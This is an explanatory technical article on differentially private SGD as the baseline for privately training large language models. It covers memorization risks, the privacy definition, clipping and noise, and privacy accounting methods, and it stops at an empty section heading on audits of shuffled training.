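# Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) as the baseline for private training of large language models

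## What does differential privacy promise about a language model's training data?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method for training machine-learning models on sensitive data. It mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the trained model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) set out the version that most later work follows and tested it on two image-classification tasks. Researchers have since applied DP-SGD to large language models and now use it as the baseline for other private training methods. The guarantee comes from differential privacy (DP), a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for statistics computed from databases. How much this guarantee protects a language model's training data depends partly on how the model takes in its training text.

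### How training text enters a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain it on a large general collection of text, often trillions of tokens. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection that suits a particular use, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a company's support tickets.

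Both stages consist of many small steps. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, and a loss function measures how badly the current weights predict the training text. At each step, the training program draws a random batch of examples and computes the gradient of their average loss. The gradient has one number per weight and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. A training example affects the finished model through the gradients it contributes, so DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds random noise.

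Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a correction to selected weight matrices, formed as the product of two much thinner matrices. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) adapted Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Full fine-tuning trained all of these weights, while LoRA trained about a million new ones.

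Developers can apply DP in pretraining or fine-tuning, and the choice determines whose data the guarantee covers. Most private training of language models happens in fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a one-billion-parameter model it pretrained entirely with DP, points out that pretraining uses the vast majority of a model's data and that private fine-tuning does not erase anything the model memorized there.

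### Why training text needs protection

Models can reproduce parts of the text they were trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorization from extractability. A model has memorized a sequence if it gives that sequence an unusually high probability. The sequence is extractable if someone can also get the model to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. To decide what counts as unusual, they compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. This comparison matters most for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, correctly supplied the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and for about 1.84% of passages from articles dated after its training cutoff. Ordinary predictability therefore explains roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization.

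The evidence is much stronger for books. By the same kind of comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and an attacker could extract 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 queries.

Unlike a published novel, fine-tuning data is often secret. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attached invented patient identifiers to real clinical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then supplied only the identifier, so that a model could answer correctly only from memory. Across this and two other datasets, memorization kept growing until training had lasted about ten times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss (the loss on text held out from training), and then leveled off. Stopping at the lowest validation loss removed much of the leakage. It helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details inside otherwise regular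 text, which would include a phone number in an email.

A model can leak sensitive details that its task doesn't require it to output. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task for which patients' names are irrelevant. They then prompted the models with the text that precedes a name. Llama 3.2 3B produced names from the dataset 945 times before fine-tuning and 4,803 times after. In models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count.

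In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a model was fine-tuned on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains a set of reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model's loss on that record resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran such an attack on pretrained models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). It beat guessing, though only moderately under typical training conditions. Its success on a record did not correlate with whether the text could be extracted, so a model can pass a test for one attack and fail a test for the other.

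An attack's average success rate can also mislead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. DP is a worst-case definition, so its guarantee covers those patients too.

### The definition

Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be two adjacent datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

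Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, which comes from the choice of batches and the added noise. An outcome is a complete trained model, and S can be any collection of models, such as all those that finish the sentence "Jane Doe's diagnosis is" with the right word. Epsilon (ε) sets the maximum factor by which one record may change the probability that the trained model is in S, apart from δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so if training without Jane Doe's record produces such a model 1% of the time, training with it may do so at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. If ε and δ were both 0, no record could have any effect, so the model could learn nothing from the data.

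Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of N would satisfy the definition under replacement with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it would completely expose someone's record every time. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ below 1/N. For *VaultGemma*, δ is about 10⁻¹⁰.

The phrase "differ in one record" leaves two choices open, one of which is the adjacency rule. Abadi and colleagues call two datasets adjacent if one contains a record that the other lacks. Other work replaces a record with a different one, or zeroes it out. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with a given ε under the add-or-remove rule may have up to twice that ε under replacement.

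The other choice is the privacy unit, which defines what counts as a record. In *VaultGemma* it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 per sequence. The developers split long documents across several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. DP also covers groups of records, but ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the guarantee is only ε ≤ 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than a million. A guarantee for everything one user has written requires a larger privacy unit, chosen before training.

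Several consequences of the definition make it practical for training:

- **Composition.** If an organization trains one model with ε = 2 and another with ε = 3 on the same records, releasing both satisfies DP with ε = 5 at worst, and the deltas add up too. The same reasoning covers the thousands of steps within one training run, although plain addition would give a uselessly large total and researchers have found much tighter ways to calculate it.
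- **Post-processing.** Nothing anyone does with the finished model, without going back to the data, can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a company compresses the model or uses it to generate text. Any set of final results corresponds to some set S of trained models that lead to them, and the inequality already holds for every S.
- **Outside knowledge.** The inequality makes no assumption about what an attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the model's weights, understands exactly how the training worked, and controls some or even all of the other records.

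### What the guarantee does not cover

DP compares a world in which a record is in the training data with one in which it is not. It does not compare what people knew before the model's release with what they know afterwards. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains this choice with a standard example. Under a before-and-after comparison, even learning that smoking causes cancer would count as a privacy violation. An insurer who learns this from a model trained on medical records can draw conclusions about a smoker that may harm them. But the insurer could have drawn the same conclusions if that person's record had been missing, so DP permits such inferences, as it must for the training to be useful. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written by Near, Darais and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST,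 describes a privacy-preserving analysis partly as one that provides useful information about the population.

The definition does not distinguish medical knowledge from a secret that occurs often. If the privacy unit is one email and the same phone number appears at the bottom of 500 emails, the guarantee protects the number little more than it protects common knowledge, because the model may still learn it from the other 499 emails when one is removed. Handling such cases requires removing duplicates or choosing a larger unit.

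### What epsilon means for an attacker

Epsilon is hard to judge on its own, but it translates directly into a limit on membership inference. This calculation assumes a very strong attacker. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), for example, the attacker knows every other record in full and the target's attributes, but not whether the target is in the data.

Suppose this attacker answers "member" whenever the trained model falls in some set S. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer when the record was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the record was not. These are the two probabilities in the definition, so

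TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also applies to the answer "not a member", with the two datasets swapped, and this gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR). *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states that the attacker's true positive rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits.

Attackers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold for answering "member". The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. If δ is negligible, the two limits are straight lines that meet where the false positive rate is 1/(1+e^ε). No attack can have an AUC larger than the area beneath these lines, which is e^ε/(1+e^ε).

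The table shows this for four values of ε. It also gives the limit at a false positive rate of 1%, because an attacker who is rarely wrong about the people they name is more dangerous. The table also shows how certain an attacker could become if they started with a suspicion of 10%.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUC | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 | 11% |
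| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.88 | 45% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 99.7% |

At ε = 0.1, even the strongest attacker does little better than random guessing. At ε = 8, the inequality permits an almost perfect attack, so it guarantees practically nothing in the worst case. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that for some procedures an attacker can reach the largest gap between true and false positive rates that DP allows, so the inequality does not always overstate the risk.

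Values of this size are nevertheless common in research on language models. Szep and colleagues trained with ε between 2 and 8, and Marek and colleagues treat 8 as a "moderate" level of privacy. Researchers choose a larger ε mainly because it requires less noise, which leaves the model more capable.

A better defense of such values than convenience is that a single pair (ε, δ) describes a whole class of procedures, including the worst one that fits, and DP-SGD is not the worst. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculated the full ROC limit for one published DP-SGD run, an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 10%, the pair alone would allow a true positive rate above 99.9%. The limit for the run itself was 61%, with an area under its curve of about 0.87, which is a real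 restriction but a loose one for medical records.

Gomez and colleagues propose replacing the pair (ε, δ) with one number, μ, which describes the attacker's task as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers μ apart. By their conversion for Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.67, and ε = 1 at the same δ to μ = 0.27. Comparing two methods by ε alone can mislead. By the same conversion, noise calibrated to ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ protects records slightly better than noise calibrated to ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

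## How does DP-SGD change an ordinary training step?

DP-SGD changes an ordinary training step by clipping each example's gradient, which means limiting its length, and adding random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Both changes come from the Gaussian mechanism, a general method for making a calculation private.

### The Gaussian mechanism

Suppose an organization wants to publish f(D), a list of numbers calculated from a dataset D. The sensitivity of f is the furthest that one record can move the result:

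S = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all adjacent datasets D and D′.

The bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent noise to each number in the list, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σS. Abadi and colleagues use the standard result that a single such release satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if ε is below 1 and σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7.

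An attacker who knows every other record can work out both possible values of f, and then has to tell apart two bell curves with standard deviation σS and centers at most S apart. The measure μ that Gomez and colleagues propose is then at most 1/σ. The same σ gives the same protection for a thousand weights or a billion, because only the noise along the line between the two centers affects the attacker's guess.

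### Where to add the noise

The simplest method would be to train normally and add noise to the finished weights. This requires knowing the sensitivity of the entire training run. Researchers can calculate it when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that its surface is a single bowl, because training runs on adjacent datasets then produce similar weights. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) uses this method.

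A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, so one record can nudge an early step towards a different valley, and thousands of later steps can widen the gap. Abadi and colleagues argue that there is in general no useful limit on how much one record can change the final weights, and that adding enough noise to those weights to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Even on small convex problems, where both methods work, well-tuned noisy gradient descent has produced better models than adding noise to the final weights, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training.

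Several groups had added noise to gradients before 2016. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of the idea, and *Beyond Membership* (2025) lists a 2012 paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal among the origins of DP-SGD. Song and colleagues introduced a version in 2013 for linear classifiers, whose loss function limits gradient length without clipping. Bassily and colleagues covered all convex losses with a known limit on gradient length. Their algorithm picks one random record per step, so an attacker cannot be sure which steps used a given record. Each step therefore adds less to the total privacy loss, which let them run n² steps on n records and come within logarithmic factors of the lowest error any private method can achieve.

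Neural networks have no built-in limit on gradient length. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) warns that a single record can change a batch's gradient so much that the computer's arithmetic overflows to infinity. Abadi and colleagues imposed a limit by clipping each example's gradient. They also drew larger random batches, found a much tighter way to calculate the total privacy loss, and showed that the method could train neural networks.

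### The algorithm line by line

Before training, the developer chooses an expected batch size B, a learning rate η, a number of steps T, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ. Let N be the number of records, θₜ the weights at the start of step t, and ℓ(θₜ, x) the loss on record x. Each step then consists of six operations:

1. Draw a batch by including each record independently with probability q = B/N.
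2. For each record xᵢ in the batch, compute its own gradient, gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ, xᵢ).
3. Clip each gradient to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Gradients no longer than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C but keep their direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate: G = Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I).
5. Divide by the expected batch size: g̃ = G/B.
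6. Update the weights: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g̃.

After T steps the developer has the final weights, and a privacy accountant computes ε and δ from σ, q and T.

Clipping sets the sensitivity of the sum in the fourth operation. Adding or removing a record changes that sum by at most C, regardless of the record's contents or the loss function. Under the replacement rule, it can change by up to 2C.

The first operation, Poisson subsampling, produces batches of varying size. The program still divides by the fixed number B, because the actual batch size depends on whether the target's record was drawn, and dividing by it would give that record a second way to influence the result. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that even the dataset size N is sensitive under the add-or-remove rule. A strict implementation would estimate N privately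 or use the zero-out rule, which treats N as public. Abadi and colleagues assumed Poisson subsampling in their analysis, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and split it into equal-sized batches.

Because the noise grows in proportion to C, the privacy guarantee depends on σ, not C. *How to DP-fy ML* cautions that some papers use σ for the noise's actual standard deviation, and that entering that number into a privacy accountant gives the wrong ε. McKenna and colleagues instead describe training runs by the noise-batch ratio σ/B, because it better predicts how well a model will learn. With C = 1, σ = 1 and B = 1,000, the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.001.

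### A worked example

In this example, the model has two weights, both equal to 1, and C = 1, σ = 1, B = 4 and η = 0.1. The random draw for this step selects three records.

| Gradient | Length | Multiplied by | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1/5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 1/2 | (0, −1) |
| **Sum:** (3.3, 2.4) | | | **Sum:** (0.9, 0.2) |

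Before any noise is added, clipping has already shortened the sum and turned it by about 23 degrees. The first record's gradient dominated the original sum, but after clipping it counts no more than the third record's gradient, which pulls the second weight in the opposite direction. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-weight example in which clipping reverses the direction of the sum. The gradients 4, −1 and −1 add up to 2, but after clipping to a maximum length of 1 they add up to −1, so a small enough step increases the average loss on the batch.

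Suppose the noise draw is (−0.5, 0.7). The noisy sum is (0.4, 0.9), and dividing by 4 gives (0.1, 0.225). The weights move from (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.9775). Ordinary training would have divided (3.3, 2.4) by 3 and moved the weights to (0.89, 0.92). With so few records, the noise is about as large as the sum of the clipped gradients. In a batch of thousands, that sum can be much larger while the noise stays the same size, which is why private training works better with large batches.

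The example also shows how DP-SGD protects the first record. Without that record, the clipped sum would have been (0.3, −0.6), which is 1 away from (0.9, 0.2). The distance would be the same if the record's gradient had been (3000, 4000). Reaching the same noisy sum without the record would have required noise of (0.1, 1.5), a less likely draw. An attacker who knew the rest of the batch could compare the two probability densities and find the result about 2.1 times as likely with the record as without it. This is weak evidence, but it accumulates over thousands of steps.

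### Why each example has its own limit

Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they usually clip only the batch's average gradient. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, so it has to compute each one separately. Ordinary training software doesn't provide these separate gradients, and computing them takes extra time and memory.

Clipping the whole batch limits the sensitivity to 2C, because one record can nearly reverse the direction of the clipped result. In the worked example, clipping the full sum (3.3, 2.4) to length 1 gives about (0.81, 0.59). Without the first record, the sum is (0.3, −1.6), which clips to about (0.18, −0.98). These two results are 1.69 apart, although neither is longer than 1. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *DataGuard*, therefore double the standard deviation of the noise when they clip the whole batch. *How to DP-fy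 ML* gives the same sensitivity of 2C for programs that clip averages over small groups of examples.

The loss of signal matters more than the doubled noise. If each example's gradient is clipped separately to length C, 1,000 similar gradients can add up to a length of 1,000C, while the noise has standard deviation σC in each coordinate. Clipping the whole batch at once limits the total to length C, so a larger batch no longer increases the signal relative to the noise.

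Whole-batch clipping has a use in federated learning, where participants train on their own devices and share only their updates. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that some of these systems treat the participant as the privacy unit, aiming to hide whether a participant took part at all, so they clip the participant's whole contribution.

### Passing the noisy gradient to Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. In the private version, DP-Adam, the program computes both from the noisy gradient g̃:

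m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g̃

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g̃²

It then moves each weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, with small corrections. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the influence of old gradients on the averages decays.

DP-Adam has the same ε as DP-SGD when the sampling, clipping and noise are the same. Adam uses only the noisy gradients and fixed constants, so the post-processing rule applies to its updates. McKenna and colleagues therefore write the last line of the algorithm as a general "OptimizerUpdate", which can be any gradient-based method. Gaponov and colleagues apply the same argument to Muon, a newer optimizer that transforms the gradients of whole weight matrices.

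The argument fails if the optimizer has any other access to the data. For example, computing v from the raw gradients would require separate noise and use part of the privacy budget. Trying several learning rates on the private data and keeping the best one also leaks information. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) acknowledges this leak and limits it by tuning on one dataset and reusing nearly the same settings on the others.

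### What the attacker may know

Computing an update from a noisy gradient causes no further privacy loss, because it is post-processing, but the next step reads the data again and releases another noisy gradient. The standard analysis therefore treats the whole sequence of noisy gradients as public. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) describes this threat model. The attacker sees every intermediate model and knows the architecture, the loss function, the starting weights and all records except the target's. Only the noise and the random choice of batches stay secret. Whoever runs the training sees the raw data, so DP-SGD offers no protection against a dishonest or hacked developer.

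Developers often release only the final model. Hiding the intermediate models can improve privacy, because the noise from later steps also masks what earlier steps revealed. Researchers have proved this benefit for convex losses. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares these results, in which the bound on privacy loss levels off after a while, whereas under the standard analysis it grows with every step.

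Hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy for every loss function. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss whose gradients store a running tally of the evidence about the target record in the weights, so the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. Nobody would train a language model with this loss, so it remains an open question how much hiding the intermediate models helps in practice.

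Cebere and colleagues came closer to real training by choosing in advance the gradients that a target record would contribute. When these gradients entered every step, hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. When they entered only some steps, the result depended on batch size. With batches large compared with the noise, an attacker who could also design the loss surface still reached the theoretical limit. With small batches, the researchers found strong evidence that hiding the models does help, though less than for convex losses. Private training of language models favors large batches, so keeping the intermediate models secret gives developers little basis for claiming a smaller ε.

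## How is the privacy loss of a whole training run calculated?

A training run releases thousands of noisy gradients, and each one gives an attacker a little more evidence about the target record. Adding up the ε of every step overstates the total, because it assumes the noise favors the attacker every time. Better privacy accountants track how the evidence varies with the noise.

### The evidence from one step

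For an outcome o, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier o is with the record than without it:

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

In the two-weight example above, the noisy sum was about 2.1 times as likely with the first record as without it, which is a privacy loss of about 0.75. The loss is a random variable because it depends on the noise. Another draw could have produced a negative loss, suggesting that the record was absent. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if its loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, whichever of the two datasets comes first in the ratio.

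Suppose every record enters every batch, so that q = 1. A record can then change the sum by at most C at each step, and the noise added to the sum has standard deviation σC. In the worst case, where the record changes the sum by the full C, the privacy loss of a step follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. With σ = 20, the mean is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which is 40 times the mean, so the loss at any single step is mostly due to chance.

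The losses from each step add up because the probabilities of independent noise draws multiply. After 100 steps, the total loss has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the random swings had all favored the attacker, they would have added up to 5, but most of them cancel out.

### The moments accountant

Abadi and colleagues exploited this cancellation with a method they call the moments accountant. For a positive number λ, it computes the log moment of each step's loss:

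K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)].

If the privacy losses of the steps are independent, their log moments add up. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, and taking the logarithm turns that product back into a sum. In real training each gradient depends on the earlier ones, but the per-step bounds can still be added because the accountant uses a bound on K(λ) that holds whatever the earlier steps produced.

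A standard inequality, Markov's, then limits the chance of a large total loss:

Pr[L ≥ ε] ≤ e^(K(λ) − λε).

Every λ gives a valid δ for a chosen ε, and the accountant keeps the smallest δ. Abadi and colleagues computed the moments numerically and found that λ up to 32 was enough for their purposes.

Before the moments accountant, the best tool was the strong composition theorem, which uses only the ε and δ of each step and ignores the shape of the noise. The moments accountant allows a noise multiplier proportional to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, while the strong composition theorem requires one larger by a factor of √ln(T/δ).

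### Rényi differential privacy and a first calculation

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines privacy directly in terms of the same quantity. A procedure satisfies Rényi DP of order α at level r if, for every pair of adjacent datasets, the Rényi divergence of order α between its two outcome distributions is at most r. This divergence equals K(λ)/λ with λ = α − 1. Each procedure then has a curve of levels, one for each order, and a developer combines procedures by adding their curves. With (ε, δ) pairs, every combination requires a new choice among many valid pairs, and the number of choices grows very quickly.

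For Gaussian noise with q = 1, the level at order α is α/(2σ²), so T steps cost Tα/(2σ²). The inequality above converts this back to ordinary DP:

ε = Tα/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Take σ = 20, T = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Then T/(2σ²) is 0.125 and ln(1/δ) is 11.51, so

ε = 0.125α + 11.51/(α − 1).

ε is 11.8 at α = 2, where the second term dominates, and 6.5 at α = 50, where the first term dominates. It is smallest when the two terms change at equal and opposite rates, which happens when (α − 1)² = 11.51/0.125 = 92.1. This gives α ≈ 10.6 and ε ≈ 1.32 + 1.20 = 2.52, so the run satisfies DP with ε of about 2.5.

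### Why random sampling strengthens privacy

Most training uses small batches, and the attacker does not know which batches contained the target record. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, showed that the worst case reduces to a one-dimensional problem, however many weights the model has. In units of C, the attacker has to distinguish noise centered on 0 from a mixture that is centered on 1 with probability q and on 0 otherwise.

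Let r be the likelihood ratio of an outcome, with the record versus without it, if the record were certain to be in the batch. If the record is instead sampled with probability q, the ratio becomes 1 + q(r − 1). When q is 0.01, for example, a ratio of 3 falls to 1.02. Over outcomes produced without the record, r − 1 averages zero, so the terms proportional to q cancel and the leading term in the privacy loss is proportional to q². For small q and σ well above 1, the Rényi level of a step is approximately q²α/(2σ²).

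This approximation makes a second calculation possible by hand. Let q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each record enters 100 batches on average, so the run lasts 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Now Tq²/(2σ²) is 1/32, or 0.03125, and

ε ≈ 0.03125α + 11.51/(α − 1).

The minimum is at α ≈ 20.2, where ε ≈ 0.63 + 0.60 = 1.23. For the same run, Abadi and colleagues computed 1.26 with the full moments accountant and 9.34 with the strong composition theorem. Training four times as long raised these figures to 2.55 and 24.22. The moments accountant's figure roughly doubled because random swings in the total privacy loss grow with the square root of the number of steps.

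If the attacker knew which batch of each epoch contained the record, 99% of the steps would be irrelevant and the other 100 steps would have q = 1. The first formula would then give ε = 15.1. Keeping the batches secret reduces ε to about 1.2, which researchers call privacy amplification by sampling.

At a fixed noise multiplier σ, the privacy loss per step at a given Rényi order is proportional to q², where q is the sampling rate. An epoch takes 1/q steps, so the total privacy loss over a fixed number of epochs is proportional to q. Very small batches are still unattractive because the noise is too large relative to their gradients.

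The hand calculation gives an estimate without a guarantee. Mironov and colleagues proved a simple formula, 2αq²/σ², which is four times as large and holds only for a limited range of settings. Their software instead computes the Rényi level numerically at any order α, whereas the original accountant handled only whole-number orders.

### Gaussian DP and privacy loss distributions

Rényi accounting still overstates ε, because Markov's inequality is loose. Researchers have two ways to recover most of the difference.

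Gaussian DP describes a run by the number μ introduced above, the distance between two bell curves that the attacker must tell apart. With q = 1, T steps give exactly μ = √T/σ, which is 0.5 in the first example. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, restate an exact formula for this case:

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives ε = 1.99, so the Rényi figure of 2.52 was about a quarter too high.

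With random sampling, the loss of one step is not normally distributed, but the sum of thousands of small losses nearly is. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, use the approximation

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(1 − q)).

For the second example, μ is about 0.255, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.95. The approximation leaves out small correction terms and requires a large privacy loss in any one step to be very unlikely, so it is better suited to quick estimates than to formal claims.

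A privacy loss distribution (PLD) accountant keeps the full distribution of the loss instead of summarizing it. It divides the range of possible losses into a fine grid and records the probability of each value. It then combines the steps by convolution, the operation that gives the distribution of a sum. Finally it computes

δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))].

An outcome whose loss barely exceeds ε adds almost nothing to this δ, whereas its full probability counts towards Pr[L ≥ ε]. The improvement can be large. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 3.43 with a Rényi accountant and 1.96 with a PLD accountant.

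The PLD result can be tightened further only by assuming a weaker attacker or adding other assumptions. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) constructs a loss function and a pair of datasets for which the result is exact when the attacker sees every intermediate model. PLD accountants are now the usual choice for proving the smallest possible ε, and Google and Microsoft both publish open-source versions. Rényi accounting remains useful where the full distribution is hard to compute. For example, *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) speeds up Rényi accounting for a newer way of forming batches.

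### Choosing the noise for a target ε

Practitioners usually choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, then search for the smallest σ that meets the privacy target. The search is easy because ε falls steadily as σ rises. In the second example, the approximate formula gives a σ of about 2.5 for ε = 2.

Feldman and colleagues calibrated two runs on a million records to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, using a PLD accountant:

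| Expected batch size | Steps | Epochs | σ | Noise-batch ratio σ/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.00075 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 2.26 | 0.00023 |

The run with larger batches needs three times the noise multiplier, but its averaged gradient is less than a third as noisy. It also makes five times as many passes over the data, so the less noisy gradients require more computing time.

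The developer should fix σ and the number of steps before training. Abadi and colleagues did so because adjusting privacy parameters based on intermediate results can invalidate the standard calculation.

### When the software shuffles instead of sampling

All the calculations with q below 1 assume Poisson subsampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Shuffling suits ordinary machine-learning systems because reading random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and some hardware requires fixed-size batches. Many developers therefore shuffle but report the ε for Poisson subsampling. *How to DP-fy ML* calls this practice common but inaccurate. Opacus, a PyTorch library, does offer Poisson subsampling.

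In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua and colleagues proved that the difference can be large. They used the zero-out rule for adjacency and compared one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, processing the records in a fixed and publicly known order gives an ε of 10.997. Shuffling them first therefore adds almost no protection.

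The proof uses a dataset in which every record except the target contributes −1 to the sum. Each batch has the same size B, so before noise every batch without the target adds up to −B. The target contributes +1, or 0 if it has been zeroed out, so its batch adds up to −B + 2 or −B + 1. Either way that batch's sum differs from the others, and the attacker only has to judge by how much. Poisson subsampling avoids this because the other records in a batch give no information about whether the target is there.

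*Scalable DP-SGD* extends the result to several epochs, both for data shuffled once and for data reshuffled before each epoch. Chua and colleagues also trained models to predict clicks on about 46 million online advertisements. At the same σ, shuffling and Poisson subsampling produced similarly accurate models. When they set σ using their analysis, shuffling needed more noise than Poisson subsampling at small ε and produced worse models. At large ε, shuffling did slightly better.

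These results are lower limits on the true ε of shuffling, which could be higher. Researchers have also proved upper limits, but Chua and colleagues found that these are often no better than the guarantee for a fixed order. A developer who has already trained with shuffling may therefore have no tight ε to report.

Poisson subsampling cannot make up for very weak noise either. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) studies a worst-case attacker over one epoch of M batches. Under both ways of forming batches, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M) for this attacker's performance to come arbitrarily close to random guessing. For 10,000 batches, this minimum is 0.23.

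### What audits of shuffled training found

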